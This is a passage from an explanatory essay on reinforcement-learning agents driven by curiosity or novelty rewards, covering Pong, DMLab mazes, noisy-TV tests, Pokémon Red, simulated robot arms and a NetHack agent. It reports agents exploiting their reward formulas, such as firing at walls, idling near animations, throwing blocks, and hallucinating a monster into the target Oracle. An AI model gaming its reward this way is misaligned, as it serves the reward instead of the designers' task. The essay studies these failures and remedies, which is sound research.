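Longer rallies always give more reward per step, but lengthening a rally from one second to ten adds 0.37, while going from ten seconds to a hundred adds only 0.07. In this example, the agent has a reason to extend rallies even without a reward for reaching the emulator's limit.

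A missed ball also changes the score on the screen, which could surprise the agent. OpenAI notes that a curious agent finds a score change rewarding only if it is visible and hard to predict. After thousands of points, an agent should predict the next digit fairly well.

The two sides cooperate because they are rewarded for surprise rather than for points. In ordinary *Pong*, one player's point is the other's loss. Surprise can benefit both sides, because both paddles appear on the same screen and a lively rally rewards the learner whichever paddle hits the ball. Two separate networks would have much the same incentive to cooperate if each were rewarded for the prediction error across the whole screen.

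OpenAI reports that an agent trained against the built-in opponent also tried to prolong the game rather than win it. In the one-player experiments, episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, and Burda and colleagues concluded that the agent was maximising bounces.

The built-in opponent probably kept those games shorter than the two-player ones. Decuir deliberately made it fallible. According to the Atari Archive, it follows the ball but skips its alignment every eight frames, so it gradually drifts out of position and misses. Curious agents controlled both paddles in the two-player games, which removed that source of misses. The function in *wrappers.py* that builds the two-player game doesn't add a time limit, although the file contains a tool for doing so. Unless other code imposed one, a long enough game would continue until the cartridge or the emulator stopped it.

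### Reaching a limit and seeking it

Reaching the program's limit is not evidence that the curious agents were seeking it. An agent seeks a limit when what happens there is part of what reinforces its behaviour. Two hand-written paddles that followed the ball perfectly would presumably also play until the colours changed, without any reward or learning.

The order of events also counts against the idea that the agents were seeking the colour change. Rallies were already growing longer before any game had reached the limit, so the colour change cannot have reinforced that early increase.

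The best argument that the agents sought out the randomly cycling colours is that the colours could have given them high intrinsic reward. The images kept coming, and the colours were hard to predict, much like a noisy TV. Further training might then have strengthened the long rallies that led to the colours.

This effect was probably weak. If the discount factor was 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps (a little over a minute) ahead kept only 0.004% of its value, so the colours could directly reinforce only the last part of a long game.

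The policy also received only the four most recent images, covering about a quarter of a second, and the manual describes no clock on the screen. Except perhaps for the score, little in that input could distinguish a game about to reach the limit from one that had just begun. At most, the colours could have made rallying in general look more valuable, which the agents were already doing.

The paper has no curve of intrinsic reward before and after the colour change, which would be the obvious thing to check. Low reward after the change would be strong evidence that the agents weren't seeking the colours. High reward would show that the colours were rewarding, but not that they had changed the agents' behaviour. The crash of the policy isn't evidence either way, because a game that ignored every action gave the agents no way to learn which actions were better, however rewarding the colours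 were.

A better experiment would show one group of agents cycling colours at the limit and another group a frozen grey screen, with everything else the same. If the agents merely ran into the limit, rallies in both groups should lengthen at about the same rate. If the colours reinforced long rallies, the first group's rallies should start to lengthen faster after its first encounters with them. Moving the limit would be a further check, because any such acceleration should move with it.

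Researchers could also add a button that starts the colour cycling immediately. If agents learned to press it instead of rallying, that would show that the colours themselves were worth pursuing under this reward. Even then, the original agents, which had no button, might have learned to rally for another reason.

### How the story changed

The paper's main text describes the event more memorably, with rallies that "break" the emulator. The caption describes it more carefully, with the agent reaching "a limit of the environment".

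OpenAI's later post and The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) both mention the long rallies but leave out the emulator's failure. The Next Web article says that two bots pitted against each other gave up on the match and "decided to see how many volleys they could achieve together". The experiment had one learner and one reward, so two players could not have made such a decision together. None of these accounts contains both the breakage and the decision, so a reader would have to combine the paper with the news article to conclude that curious agents broke the emulator on purpose.

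## Agents that produce or watch endless novelty: wall-firing, a television and Pokémon Red

The *Pong* agents had to keep hitting a ball to get a steady supply of surprises. Other agents with intrinsic rewards found easier sources. Some learned to fire a gadget at the walls of a maze, some had a television whose channel they could change, and one stayed in the first town of *Pokémon Red*, where water, flowers and passers-by kept altering the screen. The new images didn't help with the task in any of these cases, but only some of the agents changed their environment to get them.

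### Firing at the walls

Savinov and colleagues compared exploration methods in DMLab, a simulator of 3D mazes with a first-person view. The agent receives a small colour image and chooses among nine actions. Eight move or turn the agent, and the ninth fires a gadget that *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes as laser-like. Agents in earlier DMLab work usually carried the gadget whether or not it was useful for the task, and the researchers kept this standard set of actions.

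In the basic task, the agent had two minutes to reach a goal as often as it could. Each time it reached the goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from another random place. The layout and wall textures changed every episode. Because the agent sometimes started in the same room as the goal, the researchers made a harder version in which it never did. Another version had doors that lengthened the paths. They also ran a version without any task reward and measured how much of the maze the agent covered. They trained the agent on hundreds of mazes and tested it on hundreds of others.

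All the agents used PPO. Some had no bonus. Others used ICM, a form of prediction-error curiosity with features trained to infer the agent's own action. The new method rewarded agents for observations that they could not quickly reach from remembered ones. The network that judged reachability learned either beforehand, from random play, or alongside the policy. For reference, a last group earned a bonus for every new patch of floor. This bonus was computed from the agent's true position, which the other methods could not use.

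| Bonus | Basic task | Harder task | Task with doors | Area, no task reward | Area, no task reward, no fire action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 | 87 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 | 492 |
| Reachability, network trained alongside | 41.6 | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 | 457 |
| New floor, true position | 56.7 | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 | 795 |

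Each number is an average over 30 runs. In the harder task, the prediction-error agents reached about one goal per episode, and the reachability agents reached two and a half to four. This supports the paper's claim that the new method reached goals at least twice as often when rewards were very sparse. The paper also claims that the new method covered at least four times the area when there was no task reward, and the figure in the table is more than six times.

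Savinov and colleagues watched the agents and found that the prediction-error agents had learned to keep shooting at the walls until they ran out of ammunition. They did so even more without the task reward. The paper has videos but no count of shots. A count would help because an agent with no reward acts more or less at random, and so still fires about one time in nine.

According to Savinov and Lillicrap, an agent could in theory predict what a shot will look like, but this apparently takes more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The features probably made the problem worse, because they have to capture the flash that shows the agent fired in order to recover the action from the images before and after it.

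The columns without a task reward show that firing wasn't the main problem. Removing the fire action raised the prediction-error agents' coverage only from 72 to 87, and that of agents without a bonus from 191 to 217. The prediction-error agents still explored far less than agents acting at random. Based on the videos, Savinov and colleagues suggest that these agents got stuck near walls with varied textures because a small movement close to a wall changes most of the view.

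Prediction-error curiosity had some success. In another simulator, VizDoom, it reached a 100% success rate in a fixed maze with only three movement actions and a reward at the goal, though it took at least twice as long as the new method. In the DMLab task with doors, it scored 2.7, compared with 1.5 without a bonus.

Coverage was also low in mazes that the agents had not trained in. This comes closer to testing for a lasting disposition than most of the cases so far, but the test is weak because every maze came from the same generator and every agent carried the same gadget. The result shows only that the behavior persisted when the layout and wallpaper changed.

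### How a memory of reachable places removes the payoff

The reachability network learns from sequences of the agent's own observations. In the main experiments, pairs of observations at most five actions apart are labelled "near", and pairs much farther apart are labelled "far". Random play includes many shots, so the "near" examples include pairs of images from just before and just after a shot.

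During an episode, the agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations, which starts empty. At each step, the network compares the current observation with every stored one and gives each pair a value between 0 (far) and 1 (near). The method takes the 90th percentile of these values, C, and computes the bonus

b = α(β − C),

with α = 0.03 and β = 0.5 in DMLab. If b is above zero, the observation goes into memory. Once the memory is full, each new entry replaces a random old one.

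Suppose the agent's memory is full of other places when it turns into an unfamiliar corridor. Almost every comparison comes out near 0. If C is 0.1, the bonus is 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.012. If the agent then fires at the wall, a predictor would predict the flash badly and so generate a large reward. The reachability network treats the flash as one action away from the previous image, so the shot earns no more than standing still.

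Standing still earns a bonus for a short while because, with 200 entries in memory, about 20 of them must look near before the 90th percentile rises. The researchers chose the percentile over the maximum because the network makes mistakes, and with the maximum a single false match could cancel the bonus. Once the memory holds enough views of this corridor, C approaches 1 and the bonus falls toward −0.015. Each further step at the wall then brings a small penalty, whether or not the agent fires, and the agent has to move on to earn a positive bonus again.

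In *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the near-or-far judgement in a spiral maze and found that it picked out the immediate surroundings but hardly distinguished between places farther away. Their own bonus estimates how many steps separate the current observation from the nearest remembered one.

### A television with a remote control

Savinov and colleagues came across wall-firing by accident, whereas Burda and colleagues deliberately built a similar trap in the large-scale study. They had not noticed the noisy TV problem in their experiments on games, so they implemented the thought experiment by putting a television in a maze.

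The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without the television, agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added the television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

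The television drastically slowed learning, both for agents with learned features and for agents with random ones. When the experiment ran long enough, some of these agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Agents without curiosity never found it, even with no television to distract them.

A random channel keeps producing prediction errors because, like a coin flip, it can't be predicted, and the more random the outcome, the larger the average error. Burda and colleagues point out that errors also persist when an outcome only looks random because the model is too simple or the agent sees too little. Wall-firing seems to have only looked random, and a good enough predictor would have stopped it.

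The study does not explain why some agents got past the television. Perhaps they happened to reach the goal often enough for its reward to outweigh the surprise of a new channel. The plots show how much goal reward the agents earned, not how often they changed the channel, so they are not enough to determine the reason.

Later descriptions omit the agents that succeeded. Savinov and colleagues write that the agent "learns to switch channels forever", and Savinov and Lillicrap say that a surprise-seeking agent would eventually stay in front of the television forever. Both claims overstate what happened in the maze, though they follow from the thought experiment.

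Savinov and Lillicrap also give a simpler account of why memory helps, which is that after a while all the shows are in memory and stop being novel. With 30 equally likely channels, an agent would need about 120 presses on average to see them all. This can't be the whole explanation, because static never repeats, so a memory of past images would never cover it. The reachability argument works for static too, since each new pattern is only one step away from the last.

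Savinov and colleagues tested both kinds of television by filling the lower right quarter of the agent's view with either animal pictures or static. The table gives scores in the basic maze task.

| Bonus | No television | 3 pictures, changed by the agent | 30 pictures, changed by the agent | Static, always changing | Static, changed by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
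| Prediction error | 23.8 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 26.2 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |

The reachability agents coped best, including with static. But agents without a bonus also lost more than half their score, even though they had no incentive to look at the pictures, so much of the damage in this test must have come from clutter in the agent's view rather than attraction to it. The harder task is better evidence of attraction, although its scores varied a lot between runs. On that task, agents without a bonus scored 8.6 with no television and between 6.1 and 8.7 with one, while prediction-error agents fell from 11.2 to between 3.8 and 6.0.

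### Water, flowers and passers-by

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player travels between towns, catches creatures and uses them to defeat a series of gym leaders. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that he ran 40 games at once, in sessions that each covered two hours of game time and took about six minutes to run.

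Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that the first reward function he implemented was a novelty bonus based on the screen. The program shrank each screen image and looked for close matches among its stored images. If no stored image was within a set distance of the new one, the program rewarded the agent and stored the new image.

At first this worked well, and the agent quickly left its starting room and went outdoors. It then stayed in one part of the starting town instead of travelling on. Whidden found that the area had animated water, flowers and characters walking around, which together kept producing screens that counted as new. Collecting those was much easier than reaching the next town.

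An example with invented numbers shows how the threshold matters. Suppose each shrunken screen is a grid of black and white pixels, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the closest stored screen differs by more than a threshold of T pixels. The town square has water and flowers with two phases each, and three characters who each wander over their own 20 tiles.

| What differs from the closest stored screen | Pixels | Reward if T = 3 | Reward if T = 20 | Reward if T = 50 |
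|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flowers | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The water | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The position of one character | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything that moves in the square | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole scene, on a new road | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With T = 3, every new arrangement of the characters earns a reward. There are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 arrangements, so the agent can collect at least 8,000 rewards without leaving the square. The water alone could not supply that many because it has only two phases. With T = 20, the square earns no reward after the first screen, but a new road still does. With T = 50, a new road earns no reward either, so the agent has no incentive to explore.

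Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold. The animations stopped producing repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. He doesn't report the old or new threshold, or how long the agent had spent near the water. Still, the behaviour stopped when he changed one number in the reward rule, which is better evidence about its cause than a video alone would be. The fix depends on new places changing the screen more than animations do, so it could fail where a busy square is next to a plain road.

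Later *Pokémon Red* agents avoid the problem by rewarding position instead of appearance. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, gives its agent a reward of 0.005 for each map coordinate it visits for the first time in an episode. The agent also receives 2 for each completed event, such as an important battle or a step in the story, and further rewards for healing its creatures and raising their levels. Patibandla (2026) likewise rewards new tiles and first-time positions, and adds small penalties for looping or staying in place.

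The agent that Pleines and colleagues trained reached no milestones without a position bonus. With a bonus ten times the normal size, it rarely defeated the first gym leader, because it explored almost exclusively and even avoided battles and menus to save steps. The larger bonus made 40 new coordinates worth as much as one event, instead of 400. A novelty bonus can therefore distract an agent from its task even when there is no noise to exploit. Agents that started with a different creature, Bulbasaur, exploited the healing reward, which does not depend on novelty, and never reached the second milestone.

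### Which of these agents changed anything

The wall-firing agents, and any agent that switched the television channel, caused the changes that surprised them. The *Pokémon* agent only had to stay where changes were already happening. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes noise that the agent triggers with a particular action from noise that depends on the agent's state, such as a visible object wandering at random. It also includes a third kind, which depends on neither the agent's state nor its action.

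An agent's reward formula affects which kind of noise traps it. Jarrett and colleagues note that features trained to recover the agent's action can learn to filter out purely random noise but may fail when an action triggers the noise. An agent with such features might therefore ignore the flowers but still change channels. Whidden's program compared whole screens, so it treated changes the same way whether or not the agent had caused them.

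When the *Pokémon* agent waited near the water, it changed nothing that mattered to its reward. The maze agents that hugged the walls after losing the fire action changed only their own view. Firing changed the maze slightly by using up ammunition and briefly lighting a wall, and pressing the remote control changed the television's picture until the next press. The tasks didn't call for firing or changing the picture, so both count as very mild disruption. Nothing broke, and the gadget and the remote control worked as their designers intended.

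It seems to have been luck that these agents did no damage, because prediction error doesn't distinguish a flash on a wall from a wall collapsing. If the walls had crumbled a little differently with each shot, the same reward would have favoured knocking them down. That is a good reason to be careful with such agents around things that break. But it is an inference from the reward formula, because none of these experiments gave the agents anything to break.

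The television is weaker evidence for a drive to control. The agent could choose when the picture changed but not which picture came next, and the reward depended on its being unable to predict the next one. If the agent had a remote control that let it pick the channel, the predictor would soon learn which picture each button brings up, and pressing the buttons would no longer produce reward. Rewarding prediction error favours actions whose effects the agent can't predict, which is close to the opposite of control.

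### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes a remedy that works whether the agent causes the noise or finds it. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards the agent when its predictions improve, not when they are wrong. If E is the squared prediction error, the reward is

rⁱ = log E(before the latest update) − log E(now).

A second network estimates the first term by learning how large the errors used to be for similar observations and actions.

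If one round of learning halves the error for an unfamiliar room, from 1 to 0.5, the reward is log 1 − log 0.5, or about 0.69. For a coin flip, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the reward is 0. The reward is also 0 for a room that the agent has fully learned, because the error has stopped falling.

One test in the paper used images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both after about 150 steps. The bonus from Jiang and colleagues stayed higher for the random digits, although they present it as less vulnerable to noisy TVs. Their own test had added the same mild level of noise to every observation, which may be easier to cope with than noise that is stronger in one place.

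Another test used a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed static. In another, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning-progress agents visited 1,434 places on average with the static wall and 1,340 with the photographs. The other methods got worse in both versions, especially with the photographs, so noise that agents can trigger themselves seems to distract them more. In the maze without noise, the bonus from Jiang and colleagues did slightly better than learning progress.

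Agents rewarded for learning progress can explore somewhat less than others when there is no noise to avoid. In a simple driving task, they covered 77% of the possible positions and speeds, and four of the six other methods covered more. The researchers then added an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Coverage fell from 77% to 67% for learning progress, and from 91% to 13% for prediction error with features trained to recover the agent's action.

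Rewarding learning progress would probably also have stopped the wall-firing, because a shot earns nothing if the predictor isn't getting better at predicting shots. But a disruption that the agent can learn to predict, such as toppling a tower of blocks, still earns a reward until the predictor stops improving.

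## Simulated robots that move objects for the sake of novelty

The agents that fired at walls or changed channels had little else to act on. A robot with a few loose objects in reach has more options, so it better tests whether an intrinsic reward makes an agent interfere with its surroundings. In several simulators, the rewarded agents handled objects a lot, but how much and how they did so depended on the rest of the designers' setup.

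An early case comes from the large-scale 2018 study by Burda and colleagues, who changed a robot simulator's version of *Pong* to have one paddle and two balls. The agent saw only images, chose among 25 paddle movements and received prediction error as its only reward. It learned to intercept and strike the balls when they came into its area. The researchers counted bounces to measure interaction, but they describe no comparison with a randomly moving paddle. The paddle could also only hit the balls, so the experiment can't show what kind of handling the reward favours.

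### Disagreement as a reward

Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, gave a simulated robot arm four blocks and no task. Their method, CEE-US, trains five models to predict how the arm and the blocks will move. The models start from different random weights and train on different samples of the same experience, so their predictions differ most where experience is scarce. The reward is the variance of the five predictions, summed over every position, angle and speed in the scene:

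rⁱ = tr Cov(ŝ¹, …, ŝ⁵).

For example, the five models might each predict the position of one block in centimetres. If nothing touches the block, they all predict 10, and the reward is 0. If the gripper is about to strike it, they might predict 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18, and the reward is the variance of these predictions, 4. After more practice, they might predict 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16, and the reward falls to 0.4. Unlike prediction error, this reward also fades for flips of a fair coin, because all five models eventually predict 0.5.

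CEE-US chooses actions by planning instead of training a policy. At each step, a planner tries out sequences of actions inside the models and looks for those that produce the most disagreement among them over the next 30 steps. It carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again. Because disagreement can be computed before the arm moves, the planner can steer it toward outcomes the models don't yet agree on, whereas prediction error can be computed only after the outcome is observed.

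After free play, the researchers replaced the disagreement reward with a reward for a task such as stacking or throwing, and the planner used the same models, unchanged, to do the task. The models had learned a lot about how blocks behave, but the drive toward unpredictable outcomes existed only in the reward formula, which the user could replace.

### An hour of play

The arm was repeatedly moving single blocks after eight rounds of 2,000 steps. It picked blocks up after about 30 rounds, and after 50 it was frequently throwing them, flipping them and moving several at once. At 45 rounds per hour of interaction, these stages came after roughly 11, 40 and 67 minutes. The arm later solved tasks including stacking when it was rewarded for them.

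Other novelty rewards led to much less contact with objects. Sancaktar and colleagues tested prediction error, random network distillation and disagreement measured only one step ahead, each with a trained policy in place of the planner. These agents rarely touched the blocks, even after 300 rounds. In a simpler flat world, where a sphere pushes four objects, they mostly stayed in open space or at the walls.

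A novelty reward alone was not enough to make the agent handle objects. The planner also helped, as did the structure of the models, which treat each block as a separate thing that affects the others. With the same reward and planner but ordinary neural networks, the agent in the flat world needed about ten times as much experience to interact with objects to a similar degree. After only 25 rounds, the structured models disagreed mainly about the areas around objects. The ordinary networks took more than 100 rounds to give useful guidance, and they also disagreed strongly about the walls. The researchers chose the structure because they wanted curiosity to settle on objects, so we should be careful about attributing the result to novelty-seeking alone.

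All of these agents had some intrinsic reward, so the comparison shows which version leads to more handling, but not how much handling would occur without one. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (September 2026) includes that baseline. In it, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues put a simulated gripper next to one object, again without a task, and split the models' disagreement into parts for vision, touch and an internal summary of the robot's state. They then varied the weight on each part and compared the results with random actions.

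Agents rewarded for disagreement about touch grasped the object more often, while agents without that part of the reward rarely engaged with it. The tactile agents also handled the object substantially more than an agent trained directly on a sparse reward for picking it up and placing it. This is good evidence that some intrinsic rewards increase handling and others hardly do. An agent curious about what it sees can find plenty of novelty by moving its gripper through the air, without touching the object.

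With four objects in the scene, the agents rewarded only for touch concentrated on about one of them. When the reward also included visual disagreement, the agents spread their grasps over about two.

### Throwing or building

How the robots handle objects also depends on the reward. In *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023) write that novelty-seeking methods tend to prefer "chaotic" dynamics, such as throwing, flipping and poking, in which a small difference at the start grows into a large one. They attribute this to imperfect models and short planning horizons. The preference also fits the reward formula, because five models will disagree more about where a tumbling block comes to rest than about a block that the gripper sets down gently.

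Their alternative pays for order. It lists the horizontal offset between every pair of blocks, rounds the offsets, and gives a higher reward the more often the same offset recurs. If p(x) is the share of pairs with offset x, the reward is

r = Σ p(x) log p(x),

which is 0 at best and otherwise negative. Suppose there are three blocks. In a tower, all three pairs have an offset of zero, so the reward is 0. In an evenly spaced row, two pairs are one space apart and one pair is two spaces apart, which gives −0.64. Three scattered blocks with three different offsets give −1.10.

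The researchers let a simulated arm play with six blocks under the old reward, the new one, or a combination of the two. They then measured how useful the learned models were for various tasks.

| Reward during play | Tower of three | Pyramid of five | Throwing | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 40% | 14% | 49% | 73% |
| Regularity | 64% | 25% | 21% | 65% |
| Both | 75% | 49% | 32% | 63% |

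The differences in flipping are small compared with the variation between runs. In the other columns, arms that had played for order were clearly better at building, and arms that had played for disagreement were clearly better at throwing. Their play differed in the same direction. With disagreement alone, the arm flipped blocks more and kept them in the air less than with both rewards. With both, it built towers and rows without being given a task.

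When rewarded for regularity alone, the arm would make a spaced row, which its planner could not easily improve on, and then touch nothing for the rest of the episode to keep the row intact. An intrinsic reward can evidently favour leaving objects alone. In practice the effect was incomplete because errors in the learned models kept producing false predictions of improvement.

### Asking a model what is interesting

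A designer can also let a vision-language model, trained on both images and text, choose what matters. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 pairs of images from a simulator and asked which was more interesting. They trained a reward function on its answers and combined it with a reward for disagreement among learned models. The interestingness reward dominated until the agent reached an interesting situation, and then the weight on disagreement increased so that the agent would try new things there.

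The test environment was a simulated desk with buttons, blocks, a ball, a drawer and a sliding cabinet. Over a million steps, the agent interacted with most of the objects more than agents rewarded for disagreement or distillation error alone. The disagreement agent mostly stretched out its arm. The distillation agent mostly moved its arm around the middle of the desk, where it hit the buttons. Each agent had three runs, and again every agent had an intrinsic reward.

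When researchers removed the disagreement term and kept only interestingness, an agent in a dungeon game often carried a key to a locked chest and then hovered there. GPT-4 had rated standing at a chest with a key as interesting, and opening the chest would have ended the episode. This resembles the survival bonus in Atari games with the end-of-episode signal on, except that here it prevented a change to the environment. The agent opened the chest more often under the full method, which includes disagreement.

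### Why a reward for change needs a counter

All of these rewards lead to object handling indirectly, if at all. Some pay for change itself. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward an agent for the distance between its features of one observation and the next:

rⁱ = ‖φ(xₜ₊₁) − φ(xₜ)‖ / √N(xₜ₊₁),

where N counts how often the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. The features φ are of the kind trained to recover the agent's actions.

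The divisor is meant to discourage the agent from repeating the same actions in a loop. For example, an agent might start a 100-step episode in front of a door, where opening or closing the door changes the features by 1 and a step to a new place changes them by 0.5. Without the divisor, opening or closing the door at every step earns 100, while opening it once and then walking through new places earns 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The agent therefore does best by staying at the door, and the reward never fades because the features change by the same amount however often the agent opens or closes it.

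With the divisor, the first opening still earns 1. Closing the door returns the agent to its starting state, which it has now visited twice, so the closing earns 1/√2, or 0.71. The next opening also earns 0.71, the next two toggles earn 0.58 each, and the hundredth earns 0.14.

| Behaviour over 100 steps | Change alone | Change divided by √visits |
|---|---|---|
| Toggle the door at every step | 100 | 24.6 |
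| Open the door once, then walk on | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Toggle the door five times, then walk on | 52.5 | 51.1 |

Walking on now earns twice as much reward as endless toggling. But the best plan of the three still includes a few pointless toggles, because the early repeats earn more than a step does. The counter limits the loop without removing it, and resets in the next episode.

The counter also tracks whole states, so an agent can keep earning reward by putting the same objects into new combinations. A panel of ten switches in place of the door would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. An agent could go through all of them without a repeat by flipping one switch at a time, and it would receive the full reward for each of the 1,023 flips. The wandering characters in *Pokémon Red* cause the same problem, except that here the agent makes the new arrangements itself.

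In the experiments, the reward for change favoured opening doors. Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the average reward agents earned for each kind of action in a seven-room maze. Opening a door earned 0.049, compared with 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. Under prediction error, all three actions earned between 0.005 and 0.006, and distillation also rewarded them about equally. These two older rewards fell to very low values early in training, while the reward for change stayed higher even after 100 million frames.

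The researchers also trained agents without any task reward in a fixed maze of ten rooms connected by doors. An agent acting at random never left the first room in its 200 steps. Prediction-error agents reached the sixth room, count and distillation agents the ninth, and the agent rewarded for change the tenth. In mazes that differed every episode, only the agent rewarded for change still reached all ten rooms. Several intrinsic rewards therefore led agents to open doors, but this was the only way to explore the mazes, so it is weak evidence that an agent seeks change for its own sake.

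*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* rewards rare changes instead of large ones. The reward is 1/(N(s) + N(c)), where N(s) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has seen that kind of change. A first key pickup earns 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The hundredth step of the same kind earns about 0.01, even if it leads to a new place. The reward for toggling the door falls to 1/11 by the tenth toggle, because both counts rise.

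Rewarding changes for their rarity avoids having to define how large a change is. In the paper's example, a grid world represents the agent by the number 10 and a key by the number 5, so a reward based on the raw difference between successive grids is higher for walking around than for picking up the key.

The same paper comes close to testing for a lasting disposition. It trains a policy on this reward across several environments, freezes it, and uses it as a fixed bias on the actions of an agent learning a task in a new environment. The combination matched or beat earlier methods in several unseen environments. A tendency to interact with things can therefore carry over to places where the agent receives no reward for it. But the researchers designed the system to transfer this tendency, and they evaluated it by how much it helped with exploration and tasks. Like Raileanu and Rocktäschel's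 reward, this one is given for changes that happen, whereas empowerment rewards influence that an agent could exert.

### Handling and damage

The designers wanted most of this handling, since a robot that never touches a block will not learn to stack blocks. Agents can also learn to move things without any novelty reward, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did with boxes. Disruption is more worrying when it causes damage or changes that nobody can undo. The measures described here are bounces, grasps, doors opened, and the share of time in which blocks were moving, flipping or in the air. None of them distinguishes a block that the arm put down gently from one it slammed into the floor.

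The simulators also kept the consequences small. In their 2022 experiment, Sancaktar and colleagues replaced the table with a large plane so that blocks could not fall off. The arm could still throw a block out of reach, the closest thing to a permanent loss in that simulation, but each episode lasted only 100 steps. Counting the blocks out of reach at the end of each episode, with and without the disagreement reward, would be a simple first measure of harm.

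There is some reason to expect the count to be higher with the reward. Suppose handling a block earns 1 per step, while throwing it away earns 5 per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards. Over a 100-step episode, handling earns 100 and throwing earns 50. A planner that looks only 30 steps ahead compares 30 with 50, and throws. These numbers are invented, and the arm had other blocks to handle, but the example shows how a short horizon can leave out the later reward that is lost when an object is gone for good.

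On the simulated desk in *SENSEI*, the disagreement agent could push a block off the table by stretching its arm. The paper notes in a footnote that the agent still solved tasks this way, because the benchmark includes a task of that kind. In a kitchen, the same event would count as an accident. Sancaktar and colleagues warn that aimless exploration by real robots can cause damage, and suggest that their method is potentially safer. Raileanu and Rocktäschel leave distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work. One existing approach, which Iten and colleagues attribute to Huang and colleagues, combines surprise with a penalty for impacts.

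*Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) adds a novelty bonus to the training of a pretrained robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The bonus is a distillation error computed from the output of the policy's vision-language model and the robot's state. Yardımcı warns that without a limit on the bonus, a robot could drop an object or leave its workspace "because that is new", and so sets the average bonus per episode at a tenth of the reward for one success.

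Suppose dropping the object earns three times the average bonus but forfeits the reward for success. The robot then gets 0.3 for dropping it and 1.1 for finishing the job. Finishing earns more only if the bonus is carefully calibrated. In a replay of 900 stored episodes, the bonus stayed close to its target when its running statistics started from real data. When they started from default values, the average bonus grew to between 2.3 and 2.9 times the reward for success. At 2.5 times, dropping the object would earn 7.5 and finishing would earn 3.5.

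In the first two training runs, one with the bonus and one without, the bonus brought no gain on tasks that the policy had never solved. On ten tasks that the policy could already do and that were left out of training, the run with the bonus finished with 75 successes out of 100, compared with 66 for the run without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is weak evidence that the bonus does not harm existing skills. The limit on the bonus offers less protection on the unsolved tasks, which are the reason for adding the bonus. A robot that never succeeds at a task gets no reward for success, so even a small bonus for dropping things is the best reward it can get.

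## A NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal, and a puzzle generator that faked variety

Sancaktar and colleagues asked GPT-4 which images from a simulator were more interesting. An earlier method, Motif, asked a language model a similar question about lines of text from the dungeon game *NetHack*. One agent trained with Motif had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It learned to stay on the first level, eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait until another monster looked like the Oracle. The intrinsic reward helped the agent discover this trick, but it worked because the task reward was flawed.

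### From a language model's preferences to a reward

*NetHack* builds a new dungeon for every game. The player explores it level by level, fights monsters and collects items, while short messages on the screen report events such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 500,000 pairs of observations from earlier agents' games. For each pair, they asked the language model Llama 2 which message suggested better play. The prompt gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as examples of good play. Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone" because a staircase could lead to progress.

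The researchers then trained a smaller network, the reward model, to give each message a score r. The scores have to reproduce Llama 2's choices through this formula:

P(message 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Two messages with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a message's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit Llama 2's answers as closely as possible. This produces a score for any message, including those that Llama 2 never compared.

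Llama 2 takes no part in the game itself. During play, the reward model scores each message, and Motif sets the lower half of the scores to zero. It divides the rest by the cube of N, the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode:

rⁱ = r / N³.

A message with a score of 1 therefore earns 1 the first time, 0.125 the second and 0.037 the third. Even endless repeats would add only about 0.2 to the first reward. Without the counter, agents playing for the game score got stuck in loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't let them use.

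Motif has a novelty component, but Llama 2's judgments of progress determine which messages earn a reward. The highest-scoring messages include reports of opened doors, hidden passages and dead monsters, as well as prompts about whether to eat a corpse.

### An Oracle on the first level

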